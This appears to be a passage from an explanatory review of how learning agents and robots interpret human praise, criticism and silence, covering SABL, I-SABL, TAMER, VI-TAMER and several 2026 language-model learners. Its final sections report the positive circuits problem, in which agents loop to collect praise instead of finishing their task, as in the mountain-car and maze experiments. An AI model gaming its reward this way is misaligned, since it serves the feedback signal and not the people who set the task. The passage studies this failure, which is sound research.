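The game may have encouraged this by letting players click on objects, because clicking on a bowl already draws attention to it. Some players said in interviews that they had not understood what messages about objects were for. The figures therefore show that most people sometimes used a feedback channel to direct the robot, but they do not show how often people meant an ordinary green box, sent without choosing an object, to be about the robot's future actions.

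People are freer to choose when to comment if they can speak. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) recorded people talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose which toy buildings to knock down. The teachers did not wait for it to finish before speaking. Kim and colleagues sort what they said by timing into direction before an action, guidance while the robot shows what it intends to do, and feedback afterwards. Both encouragement and disapproval can fall into any of these categories.

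This weakens the contrast Thomaz draws. If trainers use both signals to steer, looking ahead does not distinguish criticism from praise. It also creates a problem for UNDO. Suppose Sophie has correctly picked up the eggs and turned towards the table, and the player sends a red box to warn it away from the oven. The robot treats the warning as criticism of its last step and turns back.

Thomaz's own solution was to give guidance a separate signal. In a later version of the game, a player could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, and Sophie would then choose an action involving that object. The feedback boxes still changed the values of past actions. Robots trained with guidance had fewer failed attempts and reached their first success sooner.

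There is still a practical reason to treat criticism differently from praise. Praise can mean "keep going", but an agent that keeps choosing highly valued actions will generally do that without an extra rule. When criticism means "stop and put it right", the agent has to change its behaviour, and a plain value update does not produce that change in time.

### Criticism before the action

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) gives the example of a child walking towards a dangerous street. Most adults would shout before the child has done anything harmful, because they are criticising what they think the child intends. If a trainer likewise reacts to what an agent seems about to do, the agent could make use of this by showing its plans.

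Knox and colleagues built this into TAMER, the learner that predicts its trainer's feedback. They used Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels that can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stay still. During each action, Nexi announces the next one aloud, for example "left". The trainer has four buttons, two to praise or criticise the current action and two to praise or criticise the announced one.

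The learning method is the same for both pairs of buttons. The new version keeps TAMER's usual record of recent actions and adds a second record of each announced action and the state in which the robot expects to take it. Feedback on an announced action becomes an example such as "turning left there would earn −1", and all the examples train the same model. The robot can therefore learn to avoid a harmful action without ever taking it.

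Announcing an action before taking it solves the problem UNDO has with irreversible actions. Sophie can't take the eggs out of the bowl, but a robot that announced it was about to add them could receive criticism while they were still in its hand. Announcing also saves time when an action can be reversed. Knox and colleagues found that the real robot took considerable time to return to its previous position after a bad move.

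In this design, both praise and criticism can apply to the robot's past actions or to its plan, and the trainer chooses a button to show which she means. The design therefore does not assume that praise and criticism have different meanings. The buttons remove the guesswork but give the trainer more to do. Knox and colleagues hoped to replace the extra buttons with tone of voice, and to have the robot show its plans by moving its eyes and head.

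Knox and colleagues trained the robot Nexi to face a person and to keep its distance, and a simulated version learned to follow someone in under five minutes. These demonstrations showed that TAMER works on a robot. But the team had not yet compared training with and without feedback on intentions, so their claim that such feedback would be a powerful improvement was still a prediction.

### Recent learners that use the content of a complaint

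Sophie and Nexi had to infer what a criticism meant from a coloured box or a button. Language model users usually type their complaints and often include the change they want. Several learners from 2026 try to use that text directly.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations between real users and coding agents (language models that write and edit software), distinguishes three kinds of pushback. In a correction, the user redirects the approach but keeps the goal, for instance by pointing out data that the agent overlooked. In a rejection, the user throws out the agent's work and asks for something completely different. In a failure report, the user says that a feature is still broken after the agent has claimed to fix it. A correction fits Leonardo's strategy of continuing with help, and a rejection fits Sophie's strategy of going back. A failure report may call for neither, because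 the agent might only need to keep working. Any single automatic response to criticism would therefore be wrong for some of these users, as would treating their criticism as only a −1.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a learner that separates a user's judgment of an answer from any correction the user offers. After each answer, a second model uses the user's reply to score the answer +1, −1 or 0. If it finds a usable correction in the reply, it also condenses that correction into a short hint. For example, "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "You should have checked the file first" produces both a score and a hint.

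A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The score applies to the whole answer, but the hint lets the program adjust the model's choice of each token. The program adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the same model would now be to choose each of several candidate tokens at every point in the answer. It then makes the tokens that the hint favours more likely and the others less likely.

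Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users, a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who shared one model. Every answer received a crude score, but only some received a hint with a detailed correction. The researchers counted the sessions before the model satisfied a user's preferences at the first attempt three times in a row. This took 10.3 sessions on average with scores and hints together, 14.1 with scores alone, and 29.7 with hints alone. The hints added something that the scores lacked, but they were too rare to train the model well by themselves.

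Another language model simulated the users in this test, and their preferences were simple, such as no bold text or a reply of at least 100 tokens. Real complaints are probably harder to turn into hints. When the model learned from each user separately, the combined method had almost no advantage over two systems that only store notes about the user's preferences (15.0 sessions against 15.1).

*TellOnce* (2026) suggests that simulated users are better at objecting than at explaining why. It uses them to train coding agents to remember a correction and apply it to later work. When checked against the judgements of five real researchers, the simulated user caught about 95 per cent of the occasions that called for a correction, but the correction it wrote matched the researcher's actual preference in only about 67 per cent of cases. Tests with simulated users may therefore show more accurately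 when people would object than what they would ask for.

Some learners can use a complaint without first turning it into a score. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, receives a full sentence, and objects. The program then trains the model towards the answer it would have given if the objection had been in its input from the start. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a similar method for shopping assistants. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the asymmetry explicit by applying written feedback only to steps that failed some criterion, while ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the agent on its overall results.

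All these methods assume that a model shown its mistake will move away from it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models can do the opposite. The paper studies agents that operate other software by writing commands. After a command had failed, and both the command and the error message were in the agent's record, all six models tested became more likely to write the same command again. When the models always chose their most likely next token, they repeated the failed command exactly in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the command in the record, and the error message had little influence. The criticism here came from software, and larger models may behave differently. But a user's complaint also arrives in a conversation that still contains the bad answer, so a designer can't assume that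 the complaint will outweigh the model's tendency to copy that answer.

A correction can also be wrong about things that a verdict of success or failure doesn't cover. A user may be right that an agent has failed to find her keys but wrong that they are in the drawer. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats such a correction as a hypothesis. The agent updates its beliefs directly from what it observes, but it doesn't accept the user's claim as fact until its observations confirm the claim or it goes and checks.

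## What should a learner conclude when the trainer says nothing?

Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish mistakes. Loftin and colleagues argue in a 2015 paper that, with such a trainer, withholding the treat is a kind of punishment. With a trainer who only scolds, silence means that the dog was right.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), point out that it is unclear what a learner should do if it encodes silence as 0. It could keep the action, because 0 is better than −1, or try a different one, which might earn +1.

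### Four training strategies

Loftin and colleagues call a trainer's habit of giving or withholding feedback a training strategy. They classify trainers by whether they give explicit feedback more than half the time after correct actions, and whether they do so after wrong ones. This produces four strategies, and they counted how many trainers used each in online studies where people trained a virtual agent.

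| Strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions with a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praise | Usually criticism | 93 | 151 |
| Reward-focused | Usually praise | Usually silence | 125 | 25 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually criticism | 6 | 1 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 | 1 |

The task was the same for both groups. A cartoon dog stood in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edges. The dog ran up, down, left or right, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The correct action was to run towards the edge the rat was coming from. The dog had no information about which points shared an edge, so it had to learn the correct action for each point separately.

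Reward-focused training was the most common strategy among the volunteers, used in 55 per cent of sessions. But Loftin and colleagues recruited many of them for their experience with dogs, through a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training and a Japanese dog forum. The rest came from a university game design class and a computer science mailing list. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to use a reward-focused strategy.

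Loftin and colleagues recruited the paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and did not select them for experience with dogs. The workers used balanced training in 85 per cent of their sessions with the dog. They earned a bonus if the agent got at least 90 per cent of its lessons right, which may have encouraged them to give as much feedback as possible. The count also leaves out sessions in which the agent learned less than half the task. Some agents in these studies ignored silence and therefore learned more slowly from a quiet trainer, so the exclusion may have removed some reward-focused sessions.

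Loftin and colleagues expected people to punish a dog less readily than a machine, so they also showed some workers a robot, a snake or a plain arrow. Between 83 and 88 per cent of those sessions were balanced too. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24 per cent of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10 to 14 per cent without the cry. They conclude that such conditions influenced people's strategies, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

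Reward-focused trainers are part of the reason praise outnumbers criticism, but they aren't necessarily lenient. A trainer who says nothing about a mistake may judge it just as harshly as one who criticises it. Almost no trainers in these studies relied mainly on punishment, so when silence did indicate a judgement, it was nearly always a negative one.

### How silence changes a probability

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by three probabilities. Her error rate, ε, is the chance that she misjudges an action. The parameter μ⁺ is the chance that she says nothing about an action she considers correct, and μ⁻ is the chance that she says nothing about one she considers wrong. A reward-focused trainer has a low μ⁺ and a high μ⁻.

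In this model the trainer first judges the action and then decides whether to respond. The chance of each response is:

| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

The formulas for silence have two parts because silence can occur in two ways. After a correct action, the trainer may recognize it as correct and say nothing, or she may mistake it for a wrong action and say nothing.

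As in the earlier example with Sophie, suppose that an agent has four possible actions and no idea which one is correct. Its trainer is reward-focused, with an error rate of 5 per cent, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. (The real error rates were similar: Loftin and colleagues estimated 8.5 per cent for the volunteers and 3.4 per cent in one of the Mechanical Turk studies.) The agent tries an action and the trainer says nothing. The chance of silence is:

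If the action is correct: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

If the action is wrong: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

The chance that the chosen action is correct therefore falls from 25 per cent to:

(0.25 × 0.14) / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) = 0.05

A criticism from the same trainer would lower the probability that the chosen action is correct to about 2 per cent, so her silence is almost as informative. One silence divides the odds that the action is correct by about 6, and one criticism divides them by 19. Two silences divide them by about 36, so they are stronger evidence than one criticism.

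The result depends on what the learner assumes about its trainer:

| Strategy the learner assumes | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chosen action after silence | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 32% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% | 25% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% | 11% |

A learner that wrongly assumes a reward-focused trainer is punishment-focused will take her silence after a mistake as approval and repeat the mistake. She will probably stay silent again, which raises the learner's confidence in the wrong action to 93 per cent. She does criticise about one mistake in ten, but one criticism doesn't outweigh roughly nine silences, so the learner still becomes more certain. Assuming a balanced trainer is safer because the learner then ignores silence.

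### SABL, which needs the strategy in advance

Loftin and colleagues turned this model into an algorithm called SABL, for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. "Bayesian" means that the agent holds a probability for each possibility and revises it as evidence arrives. The designer supplies the error rate and the two silence probabilities. The agent then works as follows:

1. In every state, it starts by giving each action the same probability of being correct.
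2. It looks at the current state and takes the action with the highest probability.
3. It waits until the end of the step and records praise, criticism or silence. If the trainer has sent several messages, it keeps only the last, so she can correct a slip.
4. For each action in turn, it works out how likely that response would have been if that action were the correct one, and multiplies the action's probability by the result.
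5. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent, then returns to the second step.

SABL treats praise and criticism as exact opposites, whatever the trainer's strategy. It departs from a symmetric learner only in how it handles silence.

Loftin and colleagues explain that giving silence a numeric value other than zero, though perhaps simpler, can mislead a learner that averages its rewards. For a punishment-focused trainer, for example, praise could count as +1 and silence as +0.5. If the trainer praises an action once and then silently approves of it three times, its average falls from 1 to 0.625, and the agent may switch to another action that she once praised by mistake. In SABL, each of those silences makes the agent more confident that the action is correct.

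### I-SABL, which works out the strategy

A designer rarely knows a trainer's strategy in advance, so Loftin and colleagues built a second version, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), which estimates the strategy during training. Suppose a rat has come from the left several times, and the trainer praised the dog whenever it ran left and said nothing when it ran in any other direction. The agent can infer from the praise that running left is correct, and therefore that her silence goes with mistakes. If she then says nothing when a rat comes from above and the dog runs right, the agent can count that silence against running right, even though she has not yet given any explicit feedback about rats from above.

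The difficulty is that the agent needs to know the correct actions to work out the strategy, and needs the strategy to work out the correct actions. It also can't compare every possible policy, since 12 lessons with four actions each allow almost 17 million of them. I-SABL uses a standard statistical method for such problems, called expectation maximisation, which alternates between the two unknowns. After each response from the trainer, it does the following:

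1. It picks a policy at random as its first guess.
2. It supposes that this policy is correct and calculates how well each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain all the feedback so far.
3. From the combinations that fit best, it calculates how much a silence should count for or against an action.
4. In each state, it gives every action a score and selects the action with the highest. These choices form its new guess.
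5. It repeats the second, third and fourth steps until the guess stops changing, and then acts on it.

The score for an action in a given state is:

score = α × (times praised − times criticised) + β × (times met with silence)

α is the weight of explicit feedback and is always positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. β is the weight of silence. It is negative if the trainer seems reward-focused, positive if she seems punishment-focused, and zero if the agent has no evidence either way. If the agent were certain that it had the reward-focused trainer from the example, a silence would count against an action about 60 per cent as much as a criticism.

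I-SABL still needs some explicit feedback. If a trainer never responds, the learner has no way to tell whether the trainer is reward-focused and has seen only mistakes, or is punishment-focused and has seen only correct actions.

### Did the agents learn faster?

In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two numeric learners that scored praise as +1 and criticism as −1. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero. SABL learned all 12 lessons in 53 per cent of sessions, while the numeric learners did so in 17 and 19 per cent.

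SABL assumed a balanced trainer in this study and so ignored silence too. This large gain must therefore have come from how it handled explicit feedback, not from interpreting silence. The numeric learners, for instance, added up all the messages within a step, so a trainer who pressed the wrong key twice doubled the error. They also chose actions by average reward, which ignores the amount of evidence. If a trainer praises the correct action five times and criticises it once by mistake, its average is 0.67. These learners would then prefer a wrong action that she has praised only once, also by mistake, because its average is 1. SABL would prefer the correct action. Loftin and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered most.

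The second study tested the use of silence by comparing I-SABL with SABL, which ignores it. I-SABL learned all 12 lessons in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for SABL, and took significantly fewer steps to learn them all. It was no faster at learning the first half or three quarters of the task, probably because it first needs enough explicit feedback to identify the trainer's strategy.

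Only 26 people completed the 83 sessions in this study, but the statistical test treated each session as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. The participants were also unusually well suited to I-SABL, because three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 44 per cent in the first study. An earlier version of the work, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), reports that all the participants in the second study came from dog-training forums. The 2015 paper instead describes the same sources as the first study, in different proportions, with only four participants who had never trained dogs. Either way, I-SABL would probably have a smaller advantage with typical Mechanical Turk workers, who gave explicit feedback on most mistakes.

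Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers to test each strategy separately. An agent moved around a 15-by-15 grid and had to work out from feedback which of 48 squares was the goal and which, if any, of two kinds of obstacle to avoid. That gave 192 possible behaviours. The simulated trainers made errors 5 per cent of the time and used the same silence probabilities as in the four-action example. The table shows the average number of steps before the agent identified the correct behaviour.

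| Trainer's real strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

When the trainer often stayed silent, I-SABL needed less than half as many steps as the learner that ignored silence. When the trainer was balanced, the two learners did about equally well, so being able to interpret silence did not hurt I-SABL's performance. SABL failed when it assumed the opposite of the trainer's real strategy and treated her silence about mistakes as approval, or her silence about correct actions as criticism.

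I-SABL also needed only about 15 explicit feedback messages from the punishment-focused trainer, compared with 39 from the balanced one. As the agent improved, this trainer had fewer mistakes to criticise, and I-SABL correctly treated her increasingly frequent silence as approval.

These are best-case results, because the simulated trainers followed the algorithm's own model exactly and never changed strategy. Real trainers sometimes change theirs. In the first volunteer study, the strategy differed between the first and second halves of about 15 per cent of sessions, most often changing from reward-focused to balanced. One participant rewarded every correct response at first, then rewarded them only at random once the dog had improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. Early in that session, silence followed only mistakes, but later it could also follow correct responses.

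I-SABL assumes that a trainer keeps one strategy for the whole session, so it could misinterpret this trainer's silences. If it had inferred that her strategy was reward-focused, ten silences would be enough to cancel six earlier praises for a correct action, unless it revised that estimate in time. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out changes of strategy and suggest extending it to include them.

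### Policy Shaping and the Pac-Man teachers

A year before SABL appeared, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues had proposed a similar approach in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Their algorithm, Advise, also treats feedback as evidence about which action is correct. Its main setting is C, the chance that a piece of feedback is right. Advise counts the "right" labels an action has received in a given state and subtracts the "wrong" ones. If the difference is Δ, the probability that the action is a good one is:

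C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If feedback is right 80 per cent of the time, an action with one more "right" than "wrong" has an 80 per cent chance of being good, and a lead of two raises this to 94 per cent. Silence doesn't change Δ, so Advise learns nothing from it. (When the teacher has only one correct action in mind for each state, as in the experiments, Advise also takes into account the labels on the other actions.)

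Ignoring silence does less harm to an Advise agent than it would to the dog in the rat game, because the dog could learn only from its trainer. An Advise agent also learns from the points it scores, so it keeps learning when the teacher says nothing. It chooses actions by multiplying the probabilities it gets from the feedback and from the points.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with a simulated teacher, in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the score of the same agent without a teacher and 1 is the maximum. With a teacher who commented on every move and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Converting the same feedback into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. With a teacher who commented on half the moves and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise dropped to 0.13 and 0.22, and one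 rival method did better in Pac-Man.

For *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. Each watched recorded games in which Pac-Man paused after every move, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they gave no feedback on 30 per cent of the moves. The researchers then trained agents on this feedback, and the agents did best when they counted every silence as approval.

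To test whether instructions could change what silence meant, the researchers had the volunteers judge the same games again, this time with the games mirrored. They told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Even with feedback from the second group, the agents did better when they took silence as approval, contrary to what those volunteers had been told.

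The instructions also affected how useful the feedback was. The table gives the average score over 1,000 games of learning on each of two boards.

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

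Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful. Perhaps they stopped praising good moves because they thought silence was enough, although Cederborg and colleagues do not report how often each group praised. A designer who wants silence to be informative may therefore have to accept that trainers will give explicit feedback less often.

Cederborg and colleagues warn that their recordings may explain why counting silence as approval helped. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, much better than chance, and agents did better when every move was labelled good than when every move was labelled bad. The rule may therefore have helped simply by steering the agent towards a competent player's moves, whatever the teachers meant by their silence, so the result does not show that people naturally mean silence as approval. With recordings of a beginner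 who mostly blundered, the same rule could have done harm.

This is consistent with the virtual dog results. The dog began with no knowledge and was usually wrong at first, and many of its trainers expressed disapproval by withholding praise. The Pac-Man agent was already playing well. In both cases, the best way to interpret silence depends on both the trainer's habits and how often the agent is right.

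### Silence from a trainer who is unsure

SABL assumes that the trainer has one correct action in mind and considers all others equally wrong. He, Chen and An (2020) point out in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* that people are often less certain. Someone choosing a lamp's brightness may be happy with several neighbouring settings. She may also say nothing because she is confused or because the setting is neither good nor bad.

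The ABLUF algorithm replaces the sharp line between correct and wrong with a bell-shaped curve. The chance of praise is highest at the trainer's favourite action and falls with distance from it, while the chance of criticism rises. The remaining probability is the chance of silence. The algorithm estimates the favourite action and the width of the curve from the feedback. Suppose a trainer praises her favourite setting 90 per cent of the time and criticises the worst settings 50 per cent of the time. With a curve one setting wide, she stays silent about 10 per cent of the time at her favourite, 25 per cent one setting away and 44 per cent two settings away.

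He and colleagues tested ABLUF with 40 students who trained a lamp with ten brightness levels to suit reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF needed 6.0 steps on average to find a student's preferred level, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL and 14.7 for a numeric learner that counted silence as zero. It was also faster than letting students choose the level themselves, which took 7.9 steps because they tended to overshoot and then had to compare similar levels. In another experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats, and ABLUF again did better than both other learners.

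Much of this advantage probably comes from how ABLUF handles praise. When a student praises a level close to her favourite, I-SABL treats this as evidence that this exact level is correct, whereas ABLUF also raises its estimate of neighbouring levels. The lamp experiment is also a poor test of ordinary silence, because students who didn't want to judge a level had to press a button marked "No Feedback". Pressing it showed that they were paying attention, which real silence does not show.

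ABLUF's formula also can't represent a trainer who praises good actions, criticises bad ones and says nothing about those that are merely acceptable, though He and colleagues give this as one meaning of silence. In the formula, the chance of silence either rises or falls steadily with distance from the favourite action, depending on whether the trainer is readier to praise or to criticise, so it can't be highest in the middle.

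### Recent learners that leave silence alone

Some recent designs draw no conclusion from silence. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from its users' reactions while it works. The latest version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict and scores it only if it is. Silence and "hmm" both fail this check, so the model learns nothing from them. Developers of chat models must also decide whether to conclude anything from users who never rate the answers.

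Lukewarm replies caused more trouble than silence, so an explicit reaction is not always easier to interpret than a missing one. The first version learned from "I guess that'll do" as if it were full approval. The larger model that served as its teacher mistook about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval, even though it had written them itself.

A trainer can also be silent about part of an action. A trainer correcting a robot arm might adjust its position but not its angle, for example because the controls make it hard to change both at once. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) compares two ways of handling the uncorrected part. One learner copied the whole corrected movement, including the parts the trainer had not touched, and so learned the robot's own errors as if the trainer had approved them. The other drew conclusions only about the corrected parts, and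 it performed better.

When the trainer says nothing, an agent can also look for a different signal. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A program uses these recordings to estimate how a person is reacting to a robot's movements, and the robot learns from the estimates. For several participants, robots trained this way did about as well late in training as robots that received detailed programmed rewards. The estimates often only had to be more accurate than chance.

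## Why can mostly positive feedback teach an agent not to finish its task?

Trainers tend to praise a learning agent more than they criticise it, partly to encourage it. If the agent adds up the feedback it expects over many future steps, finishing the task can be a worse choice than wandering about, because most steps earn some praise and reaching the goal stops the praise.

Mostly positive feedback can teach an agent not to finish its task only if the agent can return to a place and repeat what it did there. A positive circuit is a loop of actions whose feedback adds up to more than zero, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating it instead of finishing. A robot that walks in circles is in such a loop if its trainer praises parts of the circle more than she criticises the rest. Knox and Stone named the resulting failure the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from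 Human Reward* in 2012. Researchers already knew that programmed rewards could create such loops, but Knox and Stone were apparently the first to connect them with people's habit of praising.

### One step from the goal

Suppose a robot is standing next to the goal. If it steps onto the goal, the trainer gives it +1 and the task ends. If it steps away, she gives it −0.5, and when it returns to its place beside the goal, she gives it +1. This feedback is sensible, since she praises every step towards the goal and criticises every step away from it. But each trip away and back earns −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, and the robot can repeat the trip indefinitely.

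Whether looping beats finishing depends on the discount factor, γ. Let L be the value of looping forever. The robot receives −0.5 at once and +1 a step later. After two steps it is back where it started, with the same choice ahead of it:

L = −0.5 + γ + γ²L

Solving for L gives:

L = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

Finishing is worth 1. Looping is worth more when γ² + γ is greater than 1.5, which is true once γ exceeds about 0.82.

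| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 (used for Sophie) | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | No upper limit |

The trainer could try to fix this by praising the finish more strongly. With a discount factor of 0.99, that final praise would have to be worth about 25 ordinary ones. If the discount factor were 1, no amount would be enough, because the robot could always collect more by looping for longer.

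A stricter trainer might give +0.75 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and −0.75 for stepping back. The value of looping then becomes −0.75 / (1 + γ), which is negative, so the robot finishes the task whatever its discount factor. Both trainers agree about which moves are good, and their feedback differs only because the first trainer adds 0.25 to every response.

### Why a constant matters only if the task ends

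The effect of that extra 0.25 depends on whether the agent treats the task as episodic or continuing. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a goal or fails, while a continuing task never ends.

In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward adds the same amount to the value of everything the agent could do:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

The best policy therefore stays the best. In an episodic task, the agent receives the constant only until the task ends. If that takes T steps, the added value is:

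c (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This amount grows with T, so a positive constant favours policies that take longer to finish, and a negative one favours policies that end the task quickly. The constant does not affect a fully myopic learner in either kind of task, because it adds exactly c to the value of every action.

The robot beside the goal can illustrate the continuing case too. Suppose that reaching the goal no longer ends the task but puts the robot one step further back, from where it can walk to the goal again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are:

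| | Strict trainer (+0.75 and −0.75) | Generous trainer (+1 and −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal again and again | 75 | 100 |
| Looping without reaching it | −0.4 | 24.6 |
| Advantage of reaching the goal | 75.4 | 75.4 |

The generous trainer still creates a positive circuit, but the circuit does no harm because the robot can earn even more by going through the goal.

In many experiments, the distinction between episodic and continuing tasks exists only in the learning rule. When a robot reaches the goal in an episodic task, the experimenter usually puts it back at the start, and the trainer keeps praising it. But the rule counts the value of everything after the goal as zero, so the robot acts as if reaching the goal would end all feedback.

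Real trainers don't add the same amount of praise to every response. They may be generous about one detour and strict about another, and they give no feedback on some steps. Mathematically, adding the same amount to every step of a continuing task doesn't change which behavior is best, but only experiments can show whether agents also learn such tasks from the uneven praise that people give.

### Do trainers create these loops?

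Knox and Stone reported six experiments on this question in a 2015 article in *Artificial Intelligence*. They first checked how positive trainers had been in their earlier studies. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in a driving task, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative. These totals take the strength of the feedback into account, unlike the figure for Sophie's players.

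In the driving task, mountain car, a simulated car sits between two hills and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. TAMER had already learned a model of each trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone froze the 19 models and used their predictions as the reward for a different learning algorithm, which they ran with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

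All 19 models produced the worst possible final performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 of them did with 0.99. The agents had still learned to earn reward, since every model gave its agent more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Many of the agents with a discount factor of 1 drove well at first, then got worse as they learned how to collect more praise. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and all were going round in circuits.

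This experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the trainers had trained myopic agents and had never seen the far-sighted ones. They might have given less praise to a car that kept circling. To find out, Knox and Stone needed people to train far-sighted agents live.

### VI-TAMER and the maze

For the live experiments they built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of the trainer with a planning method called value iteration. A simulated frog robot has to find water in a maze of 30 cells, and the shortest route takes 19 moves. The trainer has one key for reward and one for punishment, and can press either repeatedly for a stronger signal. The program then works as follows:

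1. It uses the key presses to update a model, R, that predicts the trainer's feedback for every move in every cell.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, it goes through all 30 cells and recalculates the value V of each.
3. About every 800 milliseconds, the robot makes the move with the highest predicted feedback plus discounted value of the next cell.

The calculation in the second step is:

V(s) ← max [ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

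The symbols mean the same as in Q-learning, with cells as states and moves as actions. The program needs a map of the maze to know where each move leads. With the map, it reworks its plan across the whole maze about 40 times per move, so the plan keeps up with the trainer's latest feedback. If the robot still avoids the water, the likely cause is its objective, because it maximises that almost perfectly.

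Knox and Stone recruited people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After they removed incomplete or unusable sessions, 42 people remained. Training stopped when the robot reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

The robots did worse as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a bar chart, but their p-values fit these counts of robots that reached the water all five times: ten of ten with a discount factor of 0, seven of eight with 0.7, five of ten with 0.9 and one of seven with 1. The success rate with a discount factor of 0 was significantly higher than with 0.9 (p = .03) or 1 (p = .0006).

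The trainers did adapt their feedback. All of those with a fully myopic robot gave more praise than criticism, while most of those whose robots had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, said that the robot hardly reacted to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Part of this shift may be fair judgement, since a robot that wanders deserves more criticism.

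Within each group of robots with the same discount factor, however, those that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any that did. Fair judgement can't explain this, because fair trainers would normally praise the better robots more. The pattern is what we would expect from the positive circuits problem, since wandering earns the most reward when trainers are most generous.

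After training, Knox and Stone searched each trainer's feedback model for positive circuits, which are loops with a positive total, and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. About half of the trainers who had criticised more than they praised had created one, because over-praising a single corner of the maze is enough. The seven trainers who had not created one had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of criticism, and none of them had trained a fully myopic robot. Every fully myopic robot therefore had a positive circuit available, yet apparently every one reached the water five times.

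### Removing the end of the task

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) repeated the maze experiment with one change. The program now treated the robot's return from the water to the start as an ordinary move, so the praise predicted for the next run counted towards the value of finishing the current one.

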